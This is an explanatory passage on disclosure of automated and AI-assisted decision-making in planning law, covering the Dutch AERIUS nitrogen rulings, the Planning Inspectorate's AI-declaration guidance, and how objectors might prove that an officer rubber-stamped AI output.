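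Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a group that protects the Peel bogs, challenged permits for six farms in Noord-Brabant, including one for a farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs. Among other objections, the group complained that outsiders could find out very little about the assumptions, forecasts and calculations behind AERIUS.

The Raad van State (2017) agreed that this was a problem. It described the process as partly automated decision-making, which objectors might experience as a "black box". They could not check how the authority had reached its decision, and this could put them at a disadvantage in court. The ministers responsible therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme:

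- completely
- in good time
- on their own initiative, without waiting for a request
- in a suitable form that gave outsiders access

An objector, or her expert, had to be able to assess this material and dispute it with reasons. The material also had to be enough for a court to judge whether the permits were lawful.

The government had already published 190 factsheets with the AERIUS software, but the court still found gaps. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten of them. The calculations behind the threshold below which a project needed no permit were missing. Nobody had explained the assumed percentage of farms that would close, or how AERIUS accounted for animals moving to farms near the Peel.

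Benhadi traces the rule to earlier cases about noise. In 2015 a minister defended a road scheme in Groningen without publishing the coordinates in the noise model, and said that opponents could have made an appointment to see the coordinates. The court held that the minister should have attached the data to the noise report, put them online or at least stated where people could inspect them. Benhadi adds that programming choices matter as much as the data. In one case someone had entered a correction that the rules did not allow, but the software ignored it, so the mistake did not affect the result.

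The 2017 ruling did not decide whether the six permits could stand, because the court first asked the EU Court of Justice whether the programme complied with European nature law. About 200 similar cases had to wait. In March 2018, in a ruling on interim relief, the Council of State repeated that the choices, data and assumptions needed further support (Raad van State, 2018). The EU court replied that November, and in May 2019 the Council of State held that authorities could not use the programme to grant permits, because it relied on future benefits to nature that were not certain enough. The programme failed under nature law, not because of secrecy, and authorities kept using AERIUS for calculations.

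The disclosure rule spread beyond nitrogen cases in August 2018, when the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to automated valuations of homes for tax. English courts do not have to follow either ruling, but the Court of Appeal had already required similar disclosure in *Eisai* (2008). It held that the body that assesses medicines for the health service had to give a drug company a working version of its economic model, because the company could not test a read-only copy properly.

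For a tool that checks height limits, the Dutch standard would mean publishing the formula, the measurements, the date of each map layer and assumptions such as where ground level lies. An objector could then redo the calculation. For a language model, the council could publish the version, the instructions, the documents it received and its original output, but an objector still could not retrace the steps to its recommendation. The Dutch essay *Verwant met verband* asks whether opening an algorithm's black box is fundamentally different from opening that of expert advice. The two seem similar when the AI drafts a report, since an objector can test the stated reasons and sources even if she cannot see how the model or the expert arrived at them.

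### Disclosing AI to the Planning Inspectorate

Councils in England must now tell the Planning Inspectorate when they have used AI in a case before it. The Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* asks everyone in a case to declare if they deliberately used AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, to summarise or analyse material, or to create or alter images. The declaration should state what they used AI for and how, what checks they made, and that they take responsibility for accuracy. They do not need to declare spellcheckers or formatting tools.

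*AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) dates the current version of the guidance to 23 September 2026. The original 2024 guidance called for people to name the tool and its sources and to label AI-generated content in the document itself. A February 2026 revision replaced the labels with a short statement, and the September version dropped the request for the tool's name. That makes declarations easier to write, but an appellant who learns only that the council used "AI" cannot look up whether that tool has a known fault.

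The September version also requires a council that uses AI to summarise objections to send the inspector the originals. The Planning Inspectorate warns that sending only summaries may breach the regulations and could deprive an inspector of a material consideration that the summary left out. Under this requirement, the inspector in the earlier porch example would receive the neighbour's letter about the boundary.

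It would do so only if the case reached an inspector. The guidance does not cover the council's original decision, so a neighbour who opposes an approval gets no declaration under it. Haycock also notes that the guidance is non-statutory and non-binding, although a party that misuses AI may have to pay the other side's costs for unreasonable behaviour. He reports a growing number of very long public submissions with factual errors and no declaration, which suggests that many people do not know about the guidance or do not follow it.

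In *Planning and Environmental Appeals*, the Scottish Government division that decides planning appeals commits its staff to reviewing any AI output before using it and to logging their AI tools in a public register.

### Proving a rubber stamp

No reported English judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have decided a challenge to a council's own use of AI in a planning decision. Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court gives guidance on sharing draft Officer Reports in planning applications* (2026) describes a related case, in which an Isle of Wight officer showed the applicant a draft of her report and worked the applicant's comments into the final version. The High Court dismissed the claim. If an officer can lawfully adopt an applicant's wording, a court is unlikely to object to wording merely because it came from software. A challenger would have to show that the officer did not exercise their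 own judgement.

Challengers who use AI themselves risk relying on false citations. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with lawyers who had submitted false citations to the courts, in one instance in a housing claim against a council. The judges warned that freely available AI tools cannot do reliable legal research.

To prove that an officer rubber-stamped an output, a challenger has to show that the officer would have signed any output. English courts start by assuming that officials acted properly. They also usually infer that a decision-maker who follows a report's recommendation has accepted its reasoning, a point that arises in Estates Gazette's *Seventeen De Vere Gardens Management Ltd v Kensington and Chelsea*. This inference makes it harder to argue that nobody read the report, but it helps a challenger who has found a mistake in it, because the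 court will treat the mistake as part of the decision.

| Record | What it could show | How the council might answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's original output and the final report | The officer changed nothing | She agreed with all of it |
| Log of when she opened the draft, drawings and letters | She signed within a minute and never opened the drawings | She read them on paper or on another system |
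| Site visit notes, photographs and her own measurements | She has none, or made them after signing | The case did not need a visit |
| Sign-off times and overrides across many cases | She approves everything at the same speed | Most applications were simple and the tool was right |
| Cases in which the output was plainly wrong | She signed those too | They were isolated oversights |
| Instructions, targets and training materials | Managers expected staff to accept the output | Staff remained free to disagree |

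The strongest evidence that an officer did not properly consider an application is an obvious error, a log showing that she never opened the document that would have revealed it, and the same pattern in other cases. If the draft gives the depth as five metres, the drawing clearly shows three, and the officer signed 40 seconds after opening the draft, the council would have to explain how she had considered the application. Without the log, the council could still say that she had misread the drawing. This evidence is available only if the council kept the records.

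It is difficult to get the AI tool's output and logs in time to challenge a decision. A council normally has 20 working days to answer a request for environmental information, which covers most planning files, and a challenger has only about 30 working days to start a claim. She should therefore request these records as soon as she sees the decision notice. Once a claim is under way, the council must be candid with the court about how it reached the decision, but judges rarely order wider disclosure or let lawyers question the officer. A request may also produce very little. When someone asked Wigan Council for its policies, guidance and internal reports on AI in planning, it replied that it held none.

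A challenger who cannot prove that a decision was a rubber stamp may still be able to prove that the council withheld a document. According to Landmark Chambers' *Court quashes large Birmingham housing scheme*, Birmingham's council agreed in January 2026 to have permission for a large housing scheme quashed because it had not made the full financial viability assessment available for inspection. The High Court's *Consent Order* (2026) shows that the timing was tight, as the claimant filed 41 days after the council granted permission.

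Councils must let the public inspect background papers, which are unpublished documents that disclose important facts behind a decision and were relied on to a material extent. This requirement also covers many officer decisions. A software-generated constraint search or summary of objections could qualify as a background paper. However, the council's own officer judges which documents qualify, and no court appears to have ruled on AI output.

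A court may decline to overturn the permission even if there is clear proof that nobody read the report. If the extension met every policy and no neighbour had a good objection, the court could conclude that a careful officer would almost certainly have approved it too. A challenger should therefore look for an error that might have changed the result, and use the proof that nobody read the report to explain why the error was missed.
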